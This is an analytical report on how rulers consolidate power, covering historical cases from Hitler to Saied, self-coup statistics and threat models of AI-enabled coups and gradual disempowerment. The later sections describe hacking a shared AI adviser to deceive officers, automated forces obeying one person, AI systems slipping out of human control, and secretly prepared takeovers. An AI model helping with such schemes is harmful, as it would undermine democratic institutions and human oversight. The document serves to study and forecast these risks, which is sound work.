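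Removing a ruler usually requires people who disagree about much else to act together. *Polarization and tipping points* (Macy, Ma and colleagues, 2021) examines why Americans did not put partisan divisions aside during the Covid-19 pandemic. The researchers simulated a group of people who hold positions on various issues and shift them toward people they nearly agree with and away from people they disagree with. They varied how well the simulated people tolerated disagreement and how strongly they identified with a party, then introduced a shared threat such as a pandemic.

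Once polarization passed a critical level, it became extremely difficult to reverse, and the tipping point was hard to predict. Rensselaer's *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization*, a summary from the university where several of the researchers work, explains that restoring milder conditions reversed the trend in some cases, but in others no recovery was possible. A simulation described by AISSR (2021), a social science institute in Amsterdam, also produced tipping points and hysteresis. In that simulation the cause was social media, which helps people connect with similar people and so makes identity more important in politics.

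The agreement between the simulations makes the mechanism more plausible, but neither shows how close any country is to a tipping point. Researchers also disagree about how polarization affects rulers. In a model by Svolik that Grillo and colleagues review, voters with extreme views tolerate electoral manipulation to get the policies they want, so polarization helps the manipulator. In another model from the same review, which accounts for voters' fear and relief, polarization can discourage an attack on democracy. If Svolik's model is closer to the truth, polarization lowers *b*, the rate at which institutions take power back, and *b* may stay low after the cause of the polarization is gone.

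### Gradual disempowerment and power without a coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) set out an AI version of the ratchet, which they call gradual disempowerment. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) describes it as the erosion of people's collective influence as AI gradually takes over tasks in the economy, culture and government. Each task handed to AI slightly reduces the leverage people have as workers and taxpayers, and this can happen without anyone planning it.

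Gradual disempowerment concentrates power in human hands if a few owners or officials keep control of AI systems while everyone else loses influence. But people could also lose influence without any person gaining it, if the AI systems and the organisations that use them came to operate outside human control.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues explain how AI could gradually weaken particular institutions. Suppose an agency invites comments on a proposed rule and treats long, well-argued letters as a sign that people care about it. If people can use AI to write such letters with almost no effort, the agency can no longer tell how much anyone cares, even when every letter comes from a real citizen and breaks no rule. They describe seven ways this weakening can happen, and argue that all are already visible to some degree and that none requires full automation. The evidence that these effects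 exist is stronger than the evidence that they will add up to permanent disempowerment.

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argues that extreme concentration of power would not need a coup. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she imagined a United States that still holds elections, but where small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies running them. Most people have no job, so candidates compete to offer the best state handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

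Hadshar sees a feedback loop between wealth and power behind this. A billionaire today cannot simply turn money into an organisation of ten million people, because people have their own skills and wishes and are hard to coordinate. With enough computing power, he could copy AI workers and use the money they earned to add more. The last term of the lake model describes a similar loop, in which control produces more control.

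One objection is that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including many people who are powerful now, so they should unite to stop it. Hadshar accepts that this objection is strong, but replies that people may not understand what is happening in time, and that high stakes have not made powerful people sensible in the past. She also thinks deliberate, strategic actors will probably be involved, so her scenario is less leaderless than it first appears. If AI never improved beyond its level at the end of 2025, she would expect only moderate concentration of power.

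### An intelligence explosion as a sharp break

The argument for a sudden threshold is that AI could speed up AI research. In a scenario invented by 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI builds a system in 2029 that does AI research as well as human scientists. The system helps build a better one, which does the research even faster, and capabilities rise very quickly in what is called an intelligence explosion. Competitors start their own within months, but Apex's short head start could still become a lasting advantage if the company began far enough ahead or gained enough from the first burst. How fast such a loop would run is disputed.

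A jump in technical capability may shift political power only gradually. In the scenario, the US government puts AI development under a council of officials and company executives. By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. When the president proposes to block a merger, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. The executives could take over openly only by 2035, when they have no need to. Although the technical break is sudden, the political change takes about six years and happens mostly in small steps.

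Steady progress in AI could also produce a sudden shift in power. An army might replace its soldiers a few units at a time, with little political effect until the automated units could defeat the human ones. At that point, a commander who controlled the automated units would gain a decisive advantage, even without an intelligence explosion.

### How slow erosion can make a small shock decisive

A slow ratchet and a sudden threshold can be parts of one process. Hadshar expects a power grab to be easier if economic disempowerment weakens resistance and confusion keeps people from noticing, and she expects both to happen. 80,000 Hours describes a power grab as a possible "final step" after power has become concentrated.

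The lake model can show this if the inflow of power is fixed at *a* = 0.05 while institutions slowly weaken. The table gives the level at which control settles when it starts low, and the smallest sudden increase that would tip it into the high state.

| *b* (rate at which institutions take power back) | Level at which control settles | Sudden increase that would tip it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | None is large enough |
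| 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 0.43 | 1.96 | It tips without one |

As the ruler's control rises slowly from 0.10 to 0.21, the state goes from surviving any shock to being at risk from a small one. Someone watching only the ruler's control might conclude that little had changed. Historians might later blame a collapse on a riot or a disputed election, even though years of erosion had made it possible.

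Repair would also take more than undoing the last bit of damage. With *a* still at 0.05, control tips on its own when *b* falls to about 0.435, but it comes back down only if *b* rises above about 0.55. Strengthening institutions early is therefore much easier than rebuilding them later, and waiting for a dramatic event before acting is a poor policy.

Lakes can decline in this combined way. According to lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, phosphorus building up in the mud makes a lake's clear state less resilient and its murky state more resilient.

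The arithmetic shows that slow erosion and sudden collapse are compatible, but it doesn't establish that AI will erode institutions. AI could also raise *b*. Hadshar thinks AI tools might help ordinary people coordinate faster than they ever have, and an opposition that could organise in an afternoon would be harder to divide.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

Power could fail to return after a crisis because of either a ratchet or a threshold, so we can't tell which occurred from Higgs's history or Lührmann and Rooney's figures.

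A better way to distinguish the two is to observe what happens when a ruler stops trying to gain control. Her control should stay roughly where it is if she gained it by a ratchet, but if she has crossed a threshold, it should keep rising without any new decree, as officials and business owners adjust to her power and give her more of it. In the model, with *b* at 0.45 and *a* at 0.05, control that is pushed just past 0.33 then rises to about 1.8 without further pushing.

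If there are thresholds, we should also see few countries stay between democracy and autocracy for long, and shocks of similar size should do little harm in one decade and bring down a democracy in the next. *A third wave of autocratization is here* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2019) identifies gradual decline as characteristic of recent autocratization. That favours the ratchet as a description of the path so far, but the table's first five rows would look gradual too. Ecologists have tried to detect sudden shifts in advance from statistical signals. Contamin and Ellison (2009), for example, tried six indicators on a lake model.

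The most direct test of dependence on AI is to take the AI away. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models people who learn a skill by practising it and forget it when they delegate the work. In the simulations, average skill, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.80 while AI capability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.16 when AI capability reached 0.90. Simulated people whose skill had fallen far enough did not recover it in any practical time after the AI was removed, whereas models of ordinary decline predict a smooth loss and eventual recovery.

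The preprint is a single study of skills, and the evidence for its threshold is thin. Park and colleagues compared their model with others on average mathematics scores from seven rounds of international school tests. Their model fitted better than a straight line but only slightly better than a smooth S-shaped decline, and the scores contain no collapse. Testing people without AI would still be useful in government. A tax office could switch off its AI systems for a month to see whether its staff can still do the work, and how long they take to relearn what they have forgotten.

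## How fast rulers have consolidated power after seizing it

A ruler who has taken power consolidates it by removing the people and institutions able to take it back. How long this takes, and so how long opponents have to stop it, has varied widely. Adolf Hitler took eighteen months and Benito Mussolini about four years. In Venezuela, the opposition could still win a parliamentary election almost seventeen years after Hugo Chávez became president.

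### Germany from January 1933 to August 1934

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor legally, in a coalition whose conservative members held most of the ministries and expected to control him.

| Day | Date | What happened | Who lost the means to stop Hitler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 January 1933 | Hitler becomes chancellor. | Nobody yet |
| 29 | 28 February | After a fire at the Reichstag, the parliament building, Hindenburg signs a decree suspending civil liberties. Police arrest thousands of Communists. | The Communist Party and much of the opposition press |
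| 52 | 23 March | The Reichstag passes the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, and the cabinet can now make laws without it. | Parliament |
| 67 | 7 April | A new law lets ministers dismiss Jews and political opponents from public service, including judges. | The civil service and many of the courts |
| 92 | 2 May | The SA, the Nazi Party's stormtroopers, occupy trade-union offices. | The unions |
| 165 | 14 July | The Nazi Party becomes the only legal party. The government has already banned the Social Democrats, and the others have dissolved themselves. | The remaining parties |
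| 247 | 4 October | A new law allows only journalists on an official register to work. | The rest of the press |
| 449 | 24 April 1934 | A new People's Court takes over treason trials. | The old supreme court |
| 516 | 30 June | On Hitler's orders, the SS begins killing SA leaders and other rivals. | Rivals within the movement |
| 549 | 2 August | Hindenburg dies. Hitler takes over the presidency, and soldiers swear an oath to him personally. | The president and the army |

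Parliament had its last chance to stop Hitler 52 days after he became chancellor, when it voted on the Enabling Act. The act needed a two-thirds majority of the deputies present, and it would have fallen about six votes short if the Catholic Centre Party and its Bavarian sister party had joined the Social Democrats in voting no. But stormtroopers were standing in the chamber, and the Communist deputies were under arrest, in hiding or abroad, so Hitler might well have ignored a defeat.

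For more than a year after that, Hindenburg could still have stopped him, because he could dismiss a chancellor and was the army's supreme commander. On 21 June 1934 the defence minister, Werner von Blomberg, warned Hitler that Hindenburg would declare martial law unless he restrained the SA, which the generals saw as a rival army. The killings began nine days later. They rid the generals of their rival, but the generals had let their best opportunity to remove Hitler pass. After 2 August his opponents could remove him only by assassination, mutiny or war. Officers attempted both an assassination and a mutiny in July 1944 and failed, and foreign armies ended the regime the following year.

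Counting from Hitler's appointment makes the process look quicker than it was. Lührmann and Lindberg (2018), in *Keeping the Democratic Façade*, date the start of Germany's democratic decline to 1923. On V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, Germany lost about 7% of the scale over ten years under the Weimar Republic and then 27% in a single year under Hitler. Chancellors had relied heavily on presidential decrees since 1930, so parliament had already stopped doing much of its work when Hitler took office.

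### Italy, Peru, Venezuela, Turkey and Tunisia

The table gives the same information for five other rulers. The last column is a judgement about who could plausibly have reversed the consolidation, and historians could reasonably choose other dates.

| Case | First act | Order in which the ruler gained control | Last plausible chance to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Mussolini | October 1922: as Fascists march on Rome, the king refuses to sign a martial-law decree and appoints Mussolini. | Parliament (1923–24), press and civil service (1925), parties and political trials (1926). The army stays loyal to the king. | The king, in the second half of 1924, after Fascists murder the opposition deputy Giacomo Matteotti |
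| Peru, Alberto Fujimori | 5 April 1992: he closes Congress and suspends the constitution. | Army (before the coup), parliament and courts (April 1992), much of television (later 1990s). Parties and the civil service are already weak. | Foreign governments and lenders in spring 1992, or the officers who plot against him that November |
| Venezuela, Chávez and his successor Nicolás Maduro | February 1999: Chávez decrees a referendum on an assembly to write a new constitution. | Parliament and courts (from 1999), army (after April 2002), state oil company (2003), broadcasting (2007), the main opposition parties (late 2010s) | The parliament that the opposition wins in December 2015 |
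| Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | July 2016: he declares an emergency after a failed military coup. | Army and judges (within days), civil service and press (within months), leaders of the main Kurdish party (November 2016), parliament (2017–18) | Voters, at the presidential election of May 2023 or later |
| Tunisia, Kais Saied | 25 July 2021: he dismisses the prime minister and suspends parliament. | Army support and parliament (July 2021), courts (February to June 2022), press (September 2022), party leaders (2023). He can replace senior officials by decree from 2021. | Parties and the trade unions acting together, before early 2022 |

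How fast these rulers consolidated power depended most on when they secured the army's support. Fujimori had the high command's support before he acted, so he was able to close Congress overnight. Saied's suspension of parliament held because soldiers blocked the building's gates. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, concludes that leaders who seize extra powers succeed only if the security forces support them at least tacitly. Hitler did not command the army at first and had to move more carefully around it. Chávez did not control all of his officers either, and in April 2002 some of them removed him from office for two days.

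A legal means of removing a ruler can go unused for years, as it did in Italy. The king could dismiss Mussolini throughout the dictatorship, which was formally an ordinary procedure, step 1 on the scale of reversibility. He did nothing in 1924, when the Matteotti murder nearly brought the government down, and it took the Allied invasion of Sicily to make him use the power in July 1943.

Rapid consolidation did not make Fujimori's power permanent. Foreign pressure led him to hold elections for a new congress within eight months, and his government collapsed in 2000 after a television broadcast showed his intelligence chief bribing a politician.

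Turkey's starting date is as debatable as Germany's. Lührmann and Lindberg put it in 2005, eleven years before the failed coup of July 2016. The authorities suspended more than 2,700 judges within a day of the coup attempt. They could hardly have investigated so many people overnight, which suggests that officials had already drawn up lists. Counting from the coup would leave out the years when they probably did this.

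### What set the pace

A ruler who dismisses thousands of officials needs thousands of others who can do the work and will obey. The Nazis had about 850,000 party members when Hitler took office, and in February 1933 Hermann Göring made some 50,000 men from the SA, the SS and a nationalist veterans' league into auxiliary police in Prussia, the largest German state. Chávez had no organisation of that kind. His government fired about 18,000 employees of the state oil company after a strike in 2002 and 2003, which removed opponents but also much of the company's expertise.

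Purging rivals takes time because the ruler has to use one armed group against another. Hitler needed the SS to kill the SA's leaders and the army to stand aside. Attacking both groups at once may unite them, while attacking one first warns the other. Allies can also hesitate too long. If ten generals would all be safer with the ruler gone, each may wait for another to risk moving against him.

Learning who is loyal can be even slower, because disloyal people have good reason to act loyal. A failed coup speeds this up by making people choose sides in public. Chávez found out in April 2002 which officers would move against him, and Erdoğan learned much the same in July 2016. Erdoğan's government then dismissed over 100,000 public employees in two years, far more than could have taken part in the coup. A government that can't tell who is loyal may choose to dismiss many innocent people rather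 than keep a few plotters.

Laws also delay consolidation. Mussolini waited about a year for parliament to pass an election law that gave two thirds of the seats to the leading list if it won at least a quarter of the vote. He then had to hold an election before he could benefit from the law. Less than two months after Hitler took office, the Enabling Act freed him from nearly all such delays, which is one reason he consolidated power so much sooner.

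Rulers also have to wait for posts to fall vacant, unless they can remove the people who hold them or create new ones. Hitler waited for President Hindenburg, who was 86, to die. Chávez's supporters avoided a similar wait in 2004 by enlarging the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 and filling the new seats. Saied dismissed 57 judges in June 2022.

Rulers can do many of these things at the same time, so the total time depends on the slowest sequence of tasks that must be done one after another. Speeding up a task shortens consolidation only if it is part of that sequence. In Germany, the Nazis had disabled parliament, the parties and the unions by day 165, but Hitler took another 384 days to gain control of the army and the presidency. Even if he had passed all his laws on his first day in office, he would still have had to confront the army or wait for President Hindenburg to die.

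### When insiders can no longer remove a ruler

Seizing office often leaves a ruler more exposed to removal. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* cites data for 1945 to 2015 in which 158 of 308 leaders (51.3%) who had entered office irregularly, for instance by a coup, also left it irregularly. Among leaders who had entered by regular means, 213 of 1,472 (14.5%) left irregularly.

Svolik writes in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* that the established dictators described earlier face a much lower risk of a coup, so coups should become rarer the longer a dictator has ruled. But the same pattern could appear even if no ruler became safer. Suppose half of all new dictators are weak and face a 30% risk of removal every year, while the other half are strong and face a 5% risk. The average risk in the first year is 17.5%. By the sixth year, most of the weak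 dictators have gone and the average risk among the survivors is about 9.5%, although no individual's risk has changed. A falling rate of removal is therefore weak evidence of consolidation unless researchers can also observe the ruler gaining power.

In *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz try to observe how rulers consolidate power by looking for signs that one person controls a dictatorship, such as whether he personally directs the security police, controls officers' promotions and has created his own armed force. They argue that the struggle for control within a group begins as soon as it has seized power, and that a leader gains most when the group was already divided, because he can bargain with each faction separately. If they are right, the first months of a long dictatorship matter far more than their short length suggests.

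In *Measuring the Consolidation of Power in Nondemocracies* (2020), Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Sumner treat a leader's consolidation of power as not directly observable, and estimate it from visible signs of how he shares power with other members of the elite. Years in office are a poor substitute for this estimate because they can only rise, while the estimate can also fall.

A group can also take control of a country long before any one of its members controls the group. The Chilean armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in September 1973, but Baturo and Tolstrup, in *Personalism and Executive Takeovers*, date General Augusto Pinochet's personal rule only from 1978. Ordinary Chileans lost their means of changing the government in 1973, while Pinochet's fellow officers had about five more years to restrain him.

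### How often self-coups succeed

In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office illegally seizes extra powers. The political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, count 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the previous decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups.

The researchers count a case as a self-coup attempt only if the leader takes or sponsors a concrete, observable and illegal action against others in the regime to stay in office longer or gain power. They include Kais Saied's actions in Tunisia in 2021 and Donald Trump's attempt to overturn his election defeat in 2020. They exclude the Bolivian president Evo Morales, who got past term limits in 2017 with the courts' approval. Over half of the attempts targeted the judiciary or the legislature, and about 40%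 sought to undermine an election or keep its winner from taking office. Only a quarter involved an emergency declaration, so people who wait for one before resisting will miss most self-coups.

Other researchers use different definitions. *Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) includes legal or partly legal steps, such as avoiding term limits, and covers dictatorships as well as democracies. It identifies 495 takeovers by 279 leaders in 132 countries from 1918 to 2019. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts only sudden, illegal acts in which the leader takes a direct part, and verifies 147 cases from 1950 to 2022. It also reports that earlier datasets differ even on where and when self-coups have happened.

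The success rate is also high under a different definition. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* counts 106 attempts between 1945 and 2020 by leaders to stay beyond their term, and 86 of them (81%) succeeded. The successful leaders then stayed about eleven years on average.

A sitting president has already partly consolidated power, which probably explains much of her advantage over ordinary coup plotters. She has appointed ministers and generals, has had years to see how they behave, and can give orders that look routine. According to Chin and Wright, self-coups mostly fail when military and party elites defect, as they did within hours in South Korea in December 2024.

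### Gradual decline and sudden breaks

Most democratic declines in recent decades have been slower than Germany's. Lührmann and Lindberg identify 202 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2016, of which 62 began in democracies. They measure an episode's pace by its largest one-year fall in the democracy index. For episodes that began in democracies, the median fall was about 30% of the scale in the two earlier waves of decline and about 10% in the wave that began in the 1990s. Leaders also changed their methods, and in about 40% of the recent episodes the leader came to power legally and made no formal change to the powers or term of the office, as happened in Hungary.

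| Country | Years of decline | Index before and after | Largest fall in one year, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1923–1934 | 0.65 to 0.08 | 27% |
| Peru | 1990–1995 | 0.68 to 0.26 | 30% |
| Venezuela | 1999–2016 | 0.80 to 0.36 | 12% |
| Turkey | 2005–2016 | 0.70 to 0.34 | 7% |

Italy's democracy score fell from 0.38 to 0.06 between 1921 and 1929, but Lührmann and Lindberg classify the country as an autocracy even before Mussolini took office. Their data end before Tunisia's decline.

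Gradual decline can still be short. Three quarters of all the episodes lasted five years or less, and only a tenth lasted eight or more. In the list of episodes that began in democracies, the median gap between the first and last year is two years for episodes before the 1990s and four years for those since. The four-year figure is probably too low, because 11 of the 33 recent episodes were still under way when the data end in 2016.

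However, the length of an episode does not measure how long a ruler can still be removed. Under the coding rules, an episode starts when the index falls by at least 0.01 in a year, can include up to three years without a further fall, and counts only if the total loss reaches 0.1. It ends when the decline stops. A ruler may become irremovable well before then, or may lose the next election afterward.

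A single episode can also include both slow and sudden change. In *Post-Cold War autocratization*, Cassani and Tomini (2019) examine 46 cases from 1990 to 2015 and find that rulers often combine several methods. Peru's index was already declining when Fujimori closed Congress, and Erdoğan's state of emergency sped up a decline that had begun eleven years earlier. Even an opposition that has had years to adapt to slow erosion may have only days to respond to a sudden move.

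### The bias in studying completed cases

The six rulers compared here all succeeded, at least for several years. Studying only successes makes consolidation look inevitable, because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. It can also make consolidation look faster than it is. Suppose that half of all attempts need two years and half need eight, and that opponents have a 10% chance of stopping any attempt in each year. About 81% of the fast attempts will succeed, but only 43% of the slow ones. Fast attempts will therefore make up about 65% of the successes, compared with half of all attempts.

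Success rates have a similar problem because they depend on what counts as an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers coups of every kind from 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successes, 408 failures and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. Abandoned self-coups are probably even harder to count, since a president can sound out her generals, find them unwilling and drop the idea without leaving a record. The figure of four in five therefore covers only leaders who went ahead, most of whom presumably expected to win.

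Most leaders who weaken the limits on their power never consolidate it as fully as the six in the comparison. Baturo, Kenny and Balta (2024) note in *Leaders' experience and the transition from populism to dictatorship* that populists often use mass support to weaken constraints on the executive but rarely go on to establish personal autocracies. A president's first attack on the courts is good reason for her opponents to act, but it doesn't mean she will consolidate power as quickly as Hitler did.

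## How AI could shorten the time needed to consolidate power

Hitler took eighteen months to consolidate power, and part of that time went on desk work, such as drafting laws and deciding which officials to dismiss. Advanced AI could do such work much faster, but it would not have shortened the wait for President Hindenburg's death, which let Hitler take over the president's powers. How much time AI saves a ruler depends on how much of consolidating power is desk work, and on whether machines can replace the soldiers and police who do much of the rest.

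### Desk work and everything else

| Task | What mainly limits its pace | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting decrees and legal arguments for them | Thinking and writing | Hours of work instead of weeks |
| Vetting officials and officers | Reading files, then guessing who is secretly disloyal | Much faster reading, but the guesses stay unreliable |
| Monitoring opponents | The number of people who can watch and listen | Software does nearly all the watching |
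| Running agencies after mass dismissals | Finding and training replacements | Developers train one system and copy it |
| Arresting people, guarding buildings, facing down a mutiny | Soldiers and police | Little, until machines can do it |
| Making those machines | Factories, parts and energy | Faster design, but production still takes time |
| Getting past elections, notice periods and terms of office | The calendar | Nothing, unless the ruler breaks the law |
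| Winning over generals, judges and foreign governments | Other people's consent | Better persuasion, or less need for consent |

Many tasks involve several of these limits. Software can list police chiefs for a president to dismiss, but if one barricades himself in his headquarters, someone has to physically remove him.

The AI company Anthropic already monitors its AI agents with very few people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 the company's software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work each week and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to a human. A secret police force could use similar software to sort citizens' messages instead.

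Replacing dismissed staff is slow today, as Chávez's purge of the state oil company showed, because engineers take a long time to train. Davidson and colleagues point out that a developer could spend heavily on training one AI system and then copy its skills across an entire workforce. This would help with an oil company's accounts and planning long before it helped with repairing pipelines.

Some delays come from rules about time. In 2020 an American advisory committee met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses this example to illustrate what it calls asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up and people do not. The effect is like slowing people down, as if the past century's technology had arrived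 on schedule but everyone had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that greater intelligence cannot make an election happen before the date a constitution sets. A ruler who ignores the constitution loses the appearance of legality that helps keep officials and soldiers obedient.

### How large and fast an AI workforce could be

Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers one company could run in 2030. They start from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, which implies that the largest AI company will have chips able to perform about 10<sup>23</sup> calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>. If AI systems use computation as efficiently as brains do, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion AI workers, each thinking at human speed. Because these workers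 need no sleep or holidays, they could work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 1,800 for the average American. They would therefore do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people.

AI systems could also think faster than people. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and works 24 hours a day instead of eight, does 30 human working days of thinking in a day. At 100 times human speed, it does 300. But at ten times human speed, the same chips could run only about a tenth as many workers, so multiplying the 30 by 10 billion workers would count the same computing power twice.

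These estimates assume that the AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and that the company devotes all its computing power to this workforce. The highest estimate is 10,000 times the lowest because scientists know so little about how much computation a brain performs. Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible, partly because AI could discover more efficient methods.

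Even the lowest estimate would give a ruler more than enough AI copies to consolidate power. Erdoğan's government dismissed over 100,000 public employees in two years, about a tenth of that estimate. Raj reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A ruler is therefore more likely to lack AI that can do officials' jobs well enough than to lack enough copies of it.

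### What Amdahl's law implies for an 18-month consolidation

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the time saved when only part of a process gets faster. In *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, the blogger evnm describes a cook who chops vegetables for 15 minutes and roasts them for 45. Buying the vegetables ready-cut reduces preparation to one minute, but dinner still takes 46 minutes, down from 60.

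If a process takes time *T*, and a fraction *p* of it becomes *s* times faster, the new time is

*T* × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose that consolidation takes a ruler 18 months, and that 60% of this is work that AI can do 20 times faster. That work shrinks from 10.8 months to about 16 days. The other 7.2 months remain, so the total is about 7.7 months, and even infinitely fast AI could not bring it below 7.2. The 60% is an invented figure, and historians have not measured the share for any real case. The table shows how the total changes with this share.

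| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI twice as fast | AI 20 times as fast | AI infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.6 months | 7.7 months | 7.2 months |
| 80% | 10.8 months | 4.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 95% | 9.5 months | 1.8 months | 0.9 months |

Once AI works 20 times as fast as people, further increases in speed would save the ruler in the first row at most 16 days. Using AI for 80% of the work instead of 60% would save her more than three months. Forecasts of how quickly someone could consolidate power with AI should therefore focus more on which jobs still need people than on how fast the AI works.

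The formula assumes that tasks are done one after another, so it can overstate the time saved when they overlap. In Germany, the army and the presidency took longest to bring under control, so Hitler would still have needed about thirteen months even if the first 165 days of work had gone 20 times faster.

Opponents may also have less time than the formula implies, because they can react only to what they see. A president could prepare her decrees, dismissal lists and replacement systems before her first open move. Rulers have prepared in secret before, but they needed staff, any of whom could have warned the opposition. With AI doing the work, a president could finish the 60% before anyone else knew about it. The visible part of her consolidation would then take 7.2 months, even if the AI worked no faster than people.

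### Ways round the need for soldiers

The remaining 40% of the work is mostly obtaining and using physical force. A ruler may need less of it than expected. Davidson and colleagues cite figures showing that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain such cases. Most soldiers want to avoid fighting their comrades and to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts the announcement, soldiers start to believe it and obey, which makes it true. Some plotters have gathered the generals, told them that everyone present had already agreed to the coup, and waited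 to see whether anyone objected.

Soldiers' expectations depend on information, which AI could influence much faster than a ruler could recruit another battalion. In a hypothetical scenario by Davidson and colleagues, most of a country's officers use the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it, and it tells these officers simultaneously that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The plot would fail if enough officers phoned one another, but the scenario shows that a ruler might shorten part of the physical work without building robots.

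Machines could replace some of the soldiers. Davidson told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10% of an automated army if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. A president could openly acquire units with the singular loyalty described earlier. Armed drones today do not check whether an order is lawful before carrying it out, so she could present obedience to the commander-in-chief as normal practice.

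An executive at an AI company would find it harder to take control of the military. Davidson expects a modern army to use hundreds of different AI systems in different kinds of equipment, and expects engineers and officers to check them for foreign sabotage. Secretly giving one person control of all that equipment might be impossible.

Davidson and colleagues also consider a ruler or executive who builds a new military force in secret. Today this would take many workers and a long time, and somebody would notice. They argue that AI could design the weapons and run the factories, leaving no human workforce to report what was happening. But somebody would first have to build robots that can do nearly everything people do in those factories.

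If bluff and automated units together halved the 7.2 months of slow work, the ruler in the example would need about 4.1 months in total. If they removed nearly all of it, she could finish within weeks. Armies' decisions about which machines to buy and who commands them could therefore affect the window for reversal more than any improvement in AI's ability to draft decrees.

### How capable AI agents were by late 2026

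METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by their 50% time horizon. This is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In June 2026 Anthropic put the recent doubling time at roughly four months. Its models could complete tasks that take a human about four minutes in March 2024, and tasks that take 12 hours around two years later.

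A system with a 12-hour horizon could not necessarily replace an official for 12 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks that come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that have clear goals a computer can score. AI agents do worse on messier work. Task lengths are based on how long skilled people who are new to the project take, and an experienced official would often be quicker. A follow-up, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), applied the method to other kinds of work, such as driving and operating a computer. METR now expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It also warns that its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours, a level the best models had reached by May 2026.

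Running a tax office requires an AI to succeed more than half the time. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, the model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, but it reached 80% only on tasks that take 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Trying again doesn't always help, because an agent can fail the same task every time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

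METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, well short of the 20 times in the example. If agents are five times faster, the consolidation in the example takes 9.4 months instead of 7.7.

AI agents do best when they can check their own progress. In one experiment Anthropic describes, agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and were scored on how much of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, though the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A ruler has no such score for her plan to divide the generals, because she can try it only once. For this reason, Davidson expects AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics,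 although early studies of its ability to persuade people surprised him.

### AI that speeds up AI research

By Anthropic's count, its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that the company measured.

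More automation does not necessarily mean proportionally faster progress. The best outside evidence on the pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR examined internal data and interviewed staff over eleven weeks. Its main result, as reported in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, measured on a combined index of benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause this acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, but with great uncertainty.

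The size of the effect is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later years look better by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR studied only one company.

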